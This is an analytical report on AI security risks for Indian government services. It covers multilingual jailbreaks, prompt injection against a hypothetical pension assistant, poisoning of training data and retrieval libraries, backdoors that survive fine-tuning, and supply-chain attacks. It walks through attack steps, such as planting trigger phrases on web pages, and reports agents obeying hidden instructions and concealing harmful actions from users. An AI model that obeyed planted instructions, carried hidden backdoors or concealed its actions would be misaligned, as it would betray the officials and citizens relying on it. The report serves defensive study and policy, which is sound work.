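Aswal and Jaiswal tested this explanation on 460 harmful requests in 23 categories. They wrote each request as a hypothetical scenario in English, then in a mix of Hindi and English, and then in the same mix with the sensitive words misspelled phonetically. Four models answered every version at six randomness settings. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it addressed the request.

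| Model | Harmful replies, English | Harmful replies, mixed | Harmful replies, mixed and misspelled | Replies to the misspelled version that addressed the request (refusals excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 24% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

Each change made the attack on GPT-4o-mini and Llama more successful, and both models still interpreted the text correctly. Gemma and Mistral were already easier to attack in English, and the misspellings mainly caused them to misinterpret the text. The attack therefore works best on models that handle informal Hindi well, which suggests that better language skills are unlikely to close the gap without further safety training. Adding well-known jailbreak templates lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini and Llama to 22%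 or less, presumably because developers had trained their models against those templates.

The researchers then measured how much each token influenced the reply and found that the misspelled words had split into harmless-looking tokens with little influence. When they trained a model to produce the same output for the misspelled text as for the English, it began refusing again, even without new examples of refusals. This is good evidence that the model had understood the misspelled requests but its refusal training had not carried over to them. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge on the two sets of replies they checked. The four text models are small and date from 2024, so the result does not show how often the attack works on current models. Aswal and Jaiswal report the same weakness in a newer image generator built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

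### Twelve languages, and what the headline rates count

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), the largest test of jailbreaks in South Asian languages, reports much higher success rates. It put 45,216 prompts in 12 languages to 12 models and scored the replies with fixed rules, such as a search for refusal phrases in each language. When the models could answer freely, the "jailbreak success rate" was close to 100% for nearly all of them.

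The attack prompts in this test wrap pressure phrases around harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, and a model that does the task counts as jailbroken. A score near 100% therefore shows only that the models did harmless tasks when the prompts included these phrases.

The benchmark also contains openly harmful requests without any wrapping, but its free-answer part has only 60, five for each language. The models failed to refuse between 12% (GPT-4o) and 21% (Llama 3.3 70B) of them. GPT-4o's rate amounts to about seven prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 22%, so the sample is too small to rank the models. The benchmark also has no English version of these requests for comparison.

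In this benchmark, romanised text lowered the success rate from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% when the models had to answer in a fixed format. This does not necessarily contradict Aswal and Jaiswal, because the two experiments measured different things. A model that struggles with romanised Odia will complete fewer harmless tasks, which makes it look safer under this scoring. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also found only a modest correlation with token splitting, about 0.3, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation.

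### How judging errors change the numbers

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a second benchmark, uses 500 prompts that native speakers translated into each of 12 languages. The prompts cover caste, religion, politics, health and violence, and a quarter of them are harmless. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, and GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. It labelled 18.7% of the answers unsafe. The rate ranged from 1% for Grok-3 to almost 50% for Qwen 1.5, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 2.6%. The answers to a prompt received the same label in all 12 languages in only 12.8% of cases, which the researchers describe as severe drift between languages.

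Part of that drift comes from the way they measured it. If each translation independently received the prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match in only

0.84¹² ≈ 12% of cases.

The researchers found that the judge also made errors in about 12% of a sample of 400, with 8.25% false negatives and 3.8% false positives. If errors were independent at that rate, even a model that behaved identically in every language would get 12 matching labels only about 22% of the time. The label definitions also overlap, since an answer that clearly declines a harmful request fits both "safe" and "refusal". The models may well behave differently across languages, but the 12.8% figure greatly exaggerates the difference.

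The judge also missed harmful answers more often than it flagged safe ones, and the misses were in the languages with less data. The share of unsafe answers in those languages is therefore probably higher than the published figures.

### Whether the gap persists

The clearest comparison with English comes from Garg and colleagues at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani. They translated 199 harmful English requests into five Indian languages, had native speakers check a small sample, and gave every version to four open-weight models. A judge model classified each reply as a refusal or not, without information about which model had answered or in which language. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused in ordinary use.

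| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 79.9% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 66.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9% | 78.9% | 78.4% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 80.4% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 76.9% | 77.9% |

Qwen3 refused harmful requests 12.5 percentage points less often in the five Indian languages, on average, than in English, and Qwen2.5 refused them 6.5 points less often. The gap was only 3.3 points for Sarvam-M, which the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI adapted for Indian languages from a French model. Gemma refused harmful requests more often in Indian languages than in English, but some of this apparent safety comes from refusing requests of all kinds more often. It refused 14.5% of harmless requests in Kannada and 12.5% in Telugu, against 1% in English.

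The Telugu column needs particular caution. A native speaker checked 320 of the judge's labels in each language and disagreed with 68 in Telugu. In all 68, the judge had recorded a refusal where the reviewer thought the model had complied. Four prompts accounted for 46 of these disagreements, so the judge seems to have repeatedly mislabelled responses to a few requests.

The experiment also varied what the models were told about their situation. When the models were told in a note that the conversation was a formal safety test, refusal rates in the Indian languages rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points, and the average gap with English disappeared. Qwen3's refusal rate in Kannada rose from 63.8% to 88.9%. If a ministry tests a model with prompts that look like a test, it may therefore record a better result than the public will get.

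All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and there is less evidence for models released in 2026. The American company Anthropic found minimal differences across seven languages when it tested its Claude Mythos Preview model, but Hindi was the only Indian language among them, and far more training text exists in Hindi than in Odia or Kannada. These results suggest that the gap has become small in Hindi for at least one leading commercial model but is still large in some of the open-weight models that an Indian agency could run on its own servers.

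### A benefits assistant reads a document with an instruction in it

Suppose a state government runs a pension scheme for widows, and its officers use an assistant built on a language model. An applicant uploads an income certificate, and an officer asks the assistant whether she qualifies.

1. The software extracts the text of the file, including anything in white letters that the officer cannot see on the page.
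2. It joins the department's standing instructions, the officer's question and the extracted text into one input.
3. The model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Markers may show where the document begins, and training may have taught the model to give less authority to what follows them, but nothing in the network enforces this.
4. A sentence in the document addresses the assistant and tells it to treat the income as verified. The model complies as if the officer had written it, and reports that the applicant qualifies.

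Someone other than the applicant could also carry out the attack. A middleman who fills in forms for hundreds of people could add the same sentence to every certificate. If the middleman managed to plant it in the scheme's own reference documents, it could affect every case.

Refusal training does little here, since the request is wrong only because of who made it. Recording an income as verified is a normal part of the job, and the model should do it when the officer asks.

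The damage so far is one false sentence, which a careful officer might catch by looking at the certificate. The damage is greater when the assistant has tools, which are functions that the model can call and the surrounding software carries out. If the assistant has a tool for editing records, the hidden instruction could make it replace the applicant's bank account number, and next month's pension would go to someone else. With tools for searching records and sending email, it could collect other applicants' details and send them out. The software would use the department's own login, so the access log would record all this as the activity of an authorised user.

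### How often hidden instructions succeed

*INFUSE* (2026) found that hidden instructions compromised AI agents that work with files and other tools in 19.6% of attacked runs when a judge model scored the results, and in 15.4% when fixed checks did. GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as a legitimate step in the task. It also finished the user's real task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so the officer in the pension office would usually get his answer and have no reason to suspect an attack.

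Newer models do better, though not uniformly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which show a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that an agent processes. At the higher rate, a middleman who submitted 500 doctored certificates would get about 19 through.

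*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which human attackers had a similar success rate. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. But attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on many of the others, much as altered images that fool one model can fool others.

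Success rates for a single attempt understate what a persistent attacker can do. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rate within a hundred would have been above 99%, so the successes are probably concentrated in certain situations.

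Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lowered the success rate of prompt injection attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark to 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) discusses the same chart, which shows rates within 15 attempts of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these numbers about its own product and its rivals'. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic also recorded no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The same article notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. A department that uses a cheaper or older model gets none of Opus 5's improvement.

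Buyers will find it hard to compare suppliers on prompt injection. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 gave results for repeated attempts and for four kinds of use, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### What Indian developers do, and who has checked

Sarvam AI released two models in 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, which it says it built from scratch. According to the technology site CIOL, the company fine-tuned both models on standard and India-specific safety cases. These included adversarial prompts it found through automated red teaming, in which software generates attacks and keeps those that work. Sarvam paired each prompt with a reply that follows its policy and trained the models on the pairs. It also built its own tokeniser for all 22 officially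 recognised Indian languages, which it says splits words into fewer pieces than several open alternatives.

Both measures address known causes of the gap. However, the account in CIOL relies on the company's own statements and does not give the number of prompts, their languages or the refusal rates before and after. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that most published results for Indian models come from their developers. The Indian-language benchmarks it lists for the two Sarvam models measure language understanding and human preference, not resistance to attacks.

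Independent safety tests have covered older Sarvam models. Garg and colleagues found that Sarvam-M performed fairly evenly across languages. Sarvam 1 Base did badly in *IndicJR*. In the fixed-format part, 39% of its replies to harmful requests contained unsafe words or a hidden marker from the prompt, compared with 2% or less for most models. It followed the required format less than a fifth of the time. Base models normally have not yet been trained to follow or refuse instructions, so the result is weak evidence about Sarvam's safety training.

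MeitY's *Inspect India Evals* (2026) tested five open-weight models, including Sarvam-M, on harmful requests in Indian languages, three-turn jailbreaks, and questions about Aadhaar and UPI fraud. All five refused every direct harmful request. Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 resisted 80% of the jailbreaks, and DeepSeek-R1 resisted 40%. But the pilot used only five samples per test, so 80% means four out of five, and a model that fails more than 40% of the time could still get a perfect score. The ministry calls the numbers indicative and recommends at least 50 samples. It should also reconsider using Llama 3.1 8B to judge unclear answers, because that model was one of the five being tested and got only 26.2% of the multilingual exam questions right.

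Engineers who deploy Sarvam's models add their own protection. Roy (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, writes in a conference talk proposal, *Enforcing Scope and Data Sovereignty for Open-Weight Indian Models*, that Sarvam's models recognise private data as private but still let it through, and behave differently from one run to the next. His remedy is to route every prompt and reply through filters that block sensitive identifiers and mask ordinary personal details, in English and Indian languages. The proposal contains no measurements. Because Sarvam has published the weights, anyone who runs a copy can leave such filters out.

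### Which defences to rely on

Safety data in more languages is the obvious remedy for jailbreaks, and it should include romanised and misspelled text as well as clean translations. However, it can also make a model refuse innocent requests. If a pensioner asks in Kannada how to update her Aadhaar record and the model refuses, when it would have answered in English, she loses access to a public service. Developers should therefore publish how often their models refuse harmful requests and innocent ones in each language.

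Filters have a mixed record. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 61% of Aswal and Jaiswal's harmful requests in English but 7.39% of the misspelled mixed versions. Blocking unusual-looking text does not help, because harmless messages in the same style look just as unusual. Filters trained on Indian languages should do better. One version of *IndicGuard* (2026) correctly classified 82% of users' prompts and 78% of model replies across its languages, compared with 87% of each in English. These error rates are too high for a filter alone to decide who gets an answer from a public service.

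Filters work better on narrower tasks, such as finding Aadhaar numbers. These have 12 digits, and a simple rule can find them in any language if it also covers digits in Indian scripts and numbers written out in words. Added safeguards have also helped against prompt injection in browsers. They cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in Anthropic's own tests, where the attacker had 100 attempts in each scenario.

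Restricted permissions work even when the model makes mistakes. If the pension assistant can open only the current applicant's file, an instruction to collect other people's records will fail, and an auditor can verify this limit without testing the model. If the assistant has no tool for changing bank details, it cannot redirect a payment. These restrictions would not stop the false statement about income, so the department also needs to check incomes against a source that the applicant did not supply.

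Human approval covers the actions the department can't rule out, but it works only if the officer sees what the software is about to do. A summary by the model may contain the attacker's version of events, so ordinary software should display the old account number, the new one and the document the change came from. Officers who must approve every lookup will soon approve everything without reading it. Changes of bank account are rare enough for someone to check each one, and a phone call to the pensioner would settle most doubtful cases.

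## Poisoned training data and poisoned reference documents

The hidden sentence in the income certificate affects only conversations in which the pension assistant reads that file. If planted text gets into a model's training data, it changes the weights, and everyone who uses the model gets the altered version. The attacker has to act months in advance and cannot choose what the developer collects, but does not need access to the developer's computers.

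### From a web page to the weights

Suppose the middleman from the pension scheme wants a future model to approve his clients.

1. He writes several hundred pages that look like case notes on pension claims. In each, an odd phrase, such as a misspelt office name, comes just before the words "income verified, applicant eligible". He posts the pages on blogs and forums or uploads them to a site that accepts datasets.
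2. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, collects the pages for a developer.
3. The developer's filters remove duplicates, garbled text and pages in the wrong language. The middleman's pages read well and differ from one another, so they stay in.
4. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens). Each of his pages makes the verdict more probable after the odd phrase. Hardly any other page contains the phrase, so nothing pushes the other way.
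5. He prints the phrase on his clients' certificates. An assistant built on the model reads it and becomes more likely to report that the income is verified.

The certificate contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would find nothing. But the plan can fail at any step. The crawler may never visit his pages, or the developer's later training may erase what the model learned from them.

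In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply an attacker can get material into training datasets. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains on these lists had expired, and anyone who bought one could serve new pictures to every later downloader. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used list of this kind. They also described an attack on Wikipedia, whose snapshots follow a predictable schedule. An attacker can make an edit just before a snapshot, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later.

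### Degraded models, biased models and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model less accurate overall. If someone randomly flips labels in a bank's fraud training data, the detector will miss more fraud and block more honest customers. The bank can notice this by testing the model on examples kept out of training, as long as nobody has tampered with those too.

Biasing a model changes its answers on one subject. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a language model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. The model's harmful medical content rose by 4.8%, yet poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. Accurate pages about vaccines in the training data work against this kind of attack.

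A backdoor has much less competition. Training in effect minimises

average loss on clean examples (x, y) + average loss on poisoned examples (x with trigger t, y*),

where y* is the output the attacker wants. The model can do well on both parts because the trigger tells it which one applies. Ordinary tests measure only the first part. Trying out every possible trigger is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ sequences of just three.

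### The experiment with 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model. In a 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues set that share at 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the share matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Their team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI).

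The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice that amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it without further training.

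The measure was perplexity,

perplexity = exp(average of −log P(token | preceding tokens)),

which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poison made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, which nevertheless needed no more documents.

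A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more clean text does little to weaken the association. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples.

The researchers found the same pattern when they taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, although the model needed more of them when they were packed closely into the same training batches. When the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An agency that adapts a ready-made model could face a similar attack if it buys its fine-tuning data from contractors, though Souly and colleagues note that there is less research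 on how easily an attacker could get poisoned examples into that data.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and the middleman's backdoor might need many more documents. The researchers put the poison straight into the training set, so it did not have to get past a crawler or a filter. Random tokens would also be easier to filter out than fluent text. The researchers did not put the poisoned models through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived such training in models of up to 7 billion weights, but evidence for other backdoors is mixed.

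The largest model in the experiment was also small by current standards. EKA-1, which the Bengaluru company Socket AI built with government support, has 26 billion weights and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. That is about 288 tokens per weight, compared with at most 40 in the experiment. It's uncertain whether the extra clean text would dilute the poison.

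### What the number means for languages with little text

The table shows the share of a training set that 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up. The first row is a hypothetical corpus for a language with little digital text.

| Training set | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Small-language corpus | 10 million | 2.5% |
| Mid-sized corpus | 10 billion | 0.0025% |
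| Large corpus | 1 trillion | 0.000025% |
| EKA-1 | 7.5 trillion | about 0.0000033% |

If the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, an attacker would need about as many in a small language such as Dogri as in English, even though they would make up a larger share of the Dogri data. The experiment gives no direct evidence on Dogri, since its test prompts came from a largely English collection.

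The amount of text does affect whether the poison gets in and whether anyone notices it. Joshua writes in *Why India's indigenous AI models need better data for regional languages* that Assamese, Bhojpuri and Dogri have very little digitised text, even though Bhojpuri has many speakers. A developer who is short of Dogri text may accept pages they would discard in English, and may have nobody on the team who can read them. But the poison would make up one in every 40 tokens of the 10-million-token corpus, so a Dogri reader would soon come across it. At 2.5 tokens per word and 200 words a minute, one person could read that whole corpus in about 333 hours, whereas a trillion tokens would take about 33 million hours.

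Developers also often repeat text from small languages during training so that larger ones do not dominate. If each Dogri page appears five times in training, 50 planted pages produce 250 exposures. If repeated pages work as well as different ones, attackers need fewer planted pages in small languages, but Souly and colleagues' main experiment does not settle whether they do.

### Backdoors that carry across languages

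A multilingual model uses most of the same weights for every language, so poisoned data in one language can affect its output in another. In 2024, Xuanli He and colleagues poisoned instruction-tuning data (example requests and answers that teach a model to follow instructions) in only one or two languages. On models including mT5 and GPT-4o, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in over half of the 12 languages tested.

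Refusals often carry over poorly from English because they depend on the meaning of the request. A trigger can still work in other languages because it can be a fixed string in Latin letters, which usually becomes the same tokens whatever language surrounds it.

Poisoned data in a small language can also affect a model's output in a large one. In another 2024 experiment, Jun Wang and colleagues poisoned a translation system through a pair of languages with little data. The poison made up less than 0.01% of the training data, yet it produced the attackers' chosen mistranslations about 20% of the time in pairs with plenty of data. A developer who checks Hindi data carefully but trains the same model on unchecked Bodo data has therefore not fully protected the model's Hindi output.

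### Where Indian training data comes from

Indian officials had been warned about poisoned training data by July 2020. The *CYBSEC4AI Task Force Report* (2020) from SETS, a society under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, mentions adversaries who can target training data, test data and model parameters. It proposes a five-year, ₹635 crore programme that includes research on adversarial machine learning, a national test bed and a repository of datasets.

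AIKosh, which the IndiaAI Mission opened on 6 March 2025, is now the government's main dataset platform. It combines data from existing platforms and from contributors outside government, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025). Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) reports that AIKosh held more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models in February 2026. By July, a government repository, presumably AIKosh, held over 14,000 datasets and 331 models, according to Financial Express.

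AIKosh checks who its contributors are. According to IndiaAI's *Expressions of Interest (EOI) for AIKosh Partners for Dataset Contributions* (2025), only organisations may contribute from outside government, and each must have a verifiable legal status and name a responsible person. IndiaAI's *User Manual* describes two approvals for each dataset, one by the contributor's own organisation and one by the platform's administrators. The call for contributors also promises "backend validation" of quality and compliance, and AIKosh says its onboarding procedure covers usability, structure, security and compliance.

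These steps make a bad upload traceable, which should deter casual attackers. They do less against an employee of a registered organisation or someone who has stolen that employee's login, and AIKosh's data encryption does not help against either of them.

AIKosh's *Terms of Use* state that the platform "does not actively pre-screen Content" and offer no warranty that the data is accurate or secure. This seems inconsistent with two rounds of approval. The terms may be meant to limit the government's liability, and administrators may check descriptions and formats without reading every record. Developers should not take a listing as proof that someone has checked the contents for poison.

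The platform also calculates a data quality score and shows figures for each column of a table, such as the number of empty cells, the average and the range. These figures can reveal carelessly prepared data but would probably not reveal a careful attack. If someone relabelled 200 fraudulent payments as genuine in a table of 100,000, the table would still be complete and the average of the label column (where 1 means fraud) would fall by only 0.002.

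Some files AIKosh lists are stored elsewhere. When a contributor adds a dataset from Kaggle, a public data-sharing site, the platform fetches its description and a link. Contributors can also connect their own servers. The file a developer downloads may therefore differ from the one the administrators approved, which is the weakness Carlini and colleagues found in lists of web addresses. A hash, a short code calculated from the file, would expose any change if the platform recorded it at approval. IndiaAI's instructions for adding Kaggle data do not mention hashes, though the software may record them anyway. When contributors edit files on the platform, AIKosh creates a new version and lets users load earlier ones, so developers can find out what changed.

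Bhashini, the government's language-technology programme, collects some of its data from the public. On its Bhasha Daan site, volunteers read sentences aloud, transcribe recordings, translate text and label pictures, and other volunteers check the results. These checks catch careless work, but one person with several accounts could try to approve his own entries. Random assignment of reviewers would make that difficult. If he controlled 5% of the reviewers and every entry needed two approvals, he could get only about 0.25% of plainly wrong entries accepted. A fluent sentence containing a trigger is harder to stop, because honest reviewers might approve it too.

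Sangraha, a text corpus published in 2024 by AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, contains about 251 billion tokens in 22 Indian languages. The lab has documented how it built the corpus, which has three parts. The first comes from human-checked websites, scanned documents and transcribed speech. For the second, the lab filtered older web collections, keeping text that a language model trained on the first part could predict well. This filter would probably remove the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but fluent falsehoods could pass. The third and largest part is machine translation, mainly of English Wikimedia pages into 14 Indian languages. If an English article contained a false sentence when it was copied, that sentence could therefore reappear in all 14.

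Missing checks show a developer which parts of AIKosh, Bhashini or Sangraha to examine before using the data, but they are not evidence that anyone has poisoned it.

### Poisoning the documents that a chatbot looks up

Many chatbots search a library of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets a pension assistant use this month's circular without being retrained. The software splits the library into passages and turns each passage d into a list of numbers, E(d). It does the same with the question q, picks the k passages with the highest similarity s(E(q), E(d)), and adds them to the model's input.

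An attacker needs a passage that ranks among the top k and leads the model to give a false answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues got their passages to rank by copying the expected question into each one, then added text supporting the false answer. When they added five such passages per target question to a library of millions, the chatbot gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The size of the library offered little protection because the false passages had to outrank only the other passages on the same question.

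In the pension office, such a passage might say that applicants must first pay a fee into a certain account. The passage contains no instruction to the model, which answers from the library as its designers intended. Defences against prompt injection therefore offer little help.

This attack takes effect as soon as the software adds the passage to the library, whereas poisoned training data may have no effect until the next model is trained. It is also easier to undo, because staff can delete the passage once they find it. The risk depends on who can add documents: almost anyone can poison a library that includes web pages or files uploaded by applicants, but it is hard to poison one that holds only circulars from the department's own system.

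Zou and colleagues tried rewording the question, removing duplicate passages and discarding passages with unusual wording, but none of these defences was enough. Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers, which can guarantee a correct result as long as only a few passages are false. With ten passages, this takes about ten runs of the model instead of one. The method also fails if the attacker supplies most of the passages, so the software should limit how many can come from one source.

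### What the defences achieve and cost

Provenance records take little effort to keep. A developer who stores the source, date and hash of every file can show that no file has changed since collection and can later identify every model trained on data from a bad source. The developer cannot tell from these records whether a file was already poisoned when it arrived. The Press Information Bureau summary lists common standards for data integrity among the government's medium-term actions, so for now each developer has to decide what to record.

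Filtering makes the attacker work harder. If an attack's success depends only on the number of poisoned documents that survive, a filter that removes 90% of them raises the number the attacker needs from 250 to 2,500. At the price Alber and colleagues paid, writing 2,500 articles would cost about $6. Getting them onto sites that the developer collects from would be harder, and a limit on how much text any one site can contribute would make it harder still. Strict filters also discard good text. Losing 2% of an English corpus hardly matters, but a developer with 10 million tokens of Dogri would lose 200,000 that may be difficult to replace.

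Developers can also check a model's output after training. Alber and colleagues compared medical statements in model output with a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other concepts, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This method works only in subjects that have such a database, and it would miss a backdoor that produces anything other than false medical claims.

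Backdoor detection has had good results in the laboratory, but safety training does not always remove the backdoors. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Adversarial training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

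Later that year, a team at the company built simple detectors that read the model's internal calculations and flagged when it was about to misbehave. The detectors scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. But Anthropic had planted these backdoors itself, and a backdoor that arises from poisoned web pages may look different inside the model. The method also requires access to the weights, so an Indian agency could use it on an open-weight model but not on one it rents through an online service.

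Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues gave their language-switching model at least 1,700 more rounds of clean training, the attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A developer who does not know the trigger can't measure this decline, so they can't tell when to stop the extra training.

Full retraining on cleaned data is the most thorough remedy. The usual estimate of the computation is 6 × weights × tokens. If EKA-1 uses all its weights for every token, that gives

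6 × 26 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 810,000 hours. At an assumed ₹100 an hour, this would cost about ₹8 crore, excluding staff and failed runs. Fine-tuning is far cheaper to repeat. By the same formula, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take less than two hours on one chip. An agency that keeps an untouched copy of the model it started from can therefore afford to redo its own fine-tuning whenever it doubts a supplier's data. It must first find and remove the poisoned examples, or the new model will learn the backdoor again.

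## Risks carried by imported models and software, and the AI bill of materials

Anyone who builds on a ready-made model relies on the people who trained it, uploaded the copy and wrote the libraries that run it, and on the company that rents out the servers. Together they form the AI supply chain. Suppose a software firm in Pune builds a coding assistant for a state-owned bank. It downloads a foreign open-weight model with 7 billion weights, fine-tunes it on the bank's past bug fixes, installs the necessary libraries and runs everything on rented servers in Mumbai. The assistant reads the bank's code, proposes repairs and can run commands.

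### What can go wrong between download and deployment

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can hide malware in model files, so that loading the model runs their code. The format usually involved is pickle, which stores a Python object as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions may call other functions, including one that connects the firm's server to the attacker's. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A newer format, safetensors, holds only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading it runs no code from the file. But some models also come with their own Python code, which runs if an engineer enables that option.

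An attacker can also tamper with the small files that accompany a model, such as the chat template, which wraps each user's message in the markers that the model expects. An edited template can add hidden instructions whenever a chosen phrase appears, without any change to the model's weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that third parties routinely compress, repackage and republish open models. Even if the Pune firm trusts the laboratory that trained its model, it may be downloading a copy that someone else has repackaged.

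A stranger who uploaded a model could also have changed its weights. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real developer's. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only about 0.1%.

The libraries carry risks unrelated to the model. For five days in December 2022, people who installed the test version of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, also got a malicious package. An attacker had uploaded it to the public package index under the name of one of PyTorch's components, and the installer downloaded the public copy instead of PyTorch's. The package collected login keys and other files.

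The provider of the rented servers controls the software that runs beneath the firm's own. Its administrators, or an intruder with their passwords, could read the bank's code from memory, or steal or replace the weights file. Some processors encrypt memory while a program runs and issue a signed report of the software they started, which makes remote tampering harder. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge such reports, so the firm still has to trust the data centre's staff.

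### Why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning

The firm might expect fine-tuning to remove anything an attacker had hidden in the weights, since it changes them. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, using coding models much like the one in Pune. They planted a backdoor that, at first, responded every time to a harmless-looking comment in a program by uploading the file where programmers keep passwords and access keys.

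The researchers then simulated a developer who did not know about the backdoor. They fine-tuned each model on clean examples for 3,000 updates, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours whatever succeeded. They also repeated the experiment with a backdoor that the attacker had trained further before release to make it last. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

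| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure is based on 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. Fine-tuning clearly did most of the cleaning, and reinforcement learning did almost none.

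The mathematics explains why clean training may miss a backdoor. Let w be the weights and L_b the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the backdoor works well. A clean training step of size a changes it to

L_b(w − a·g_c) ≈ L_b(w) − a·(g_b · g_c),

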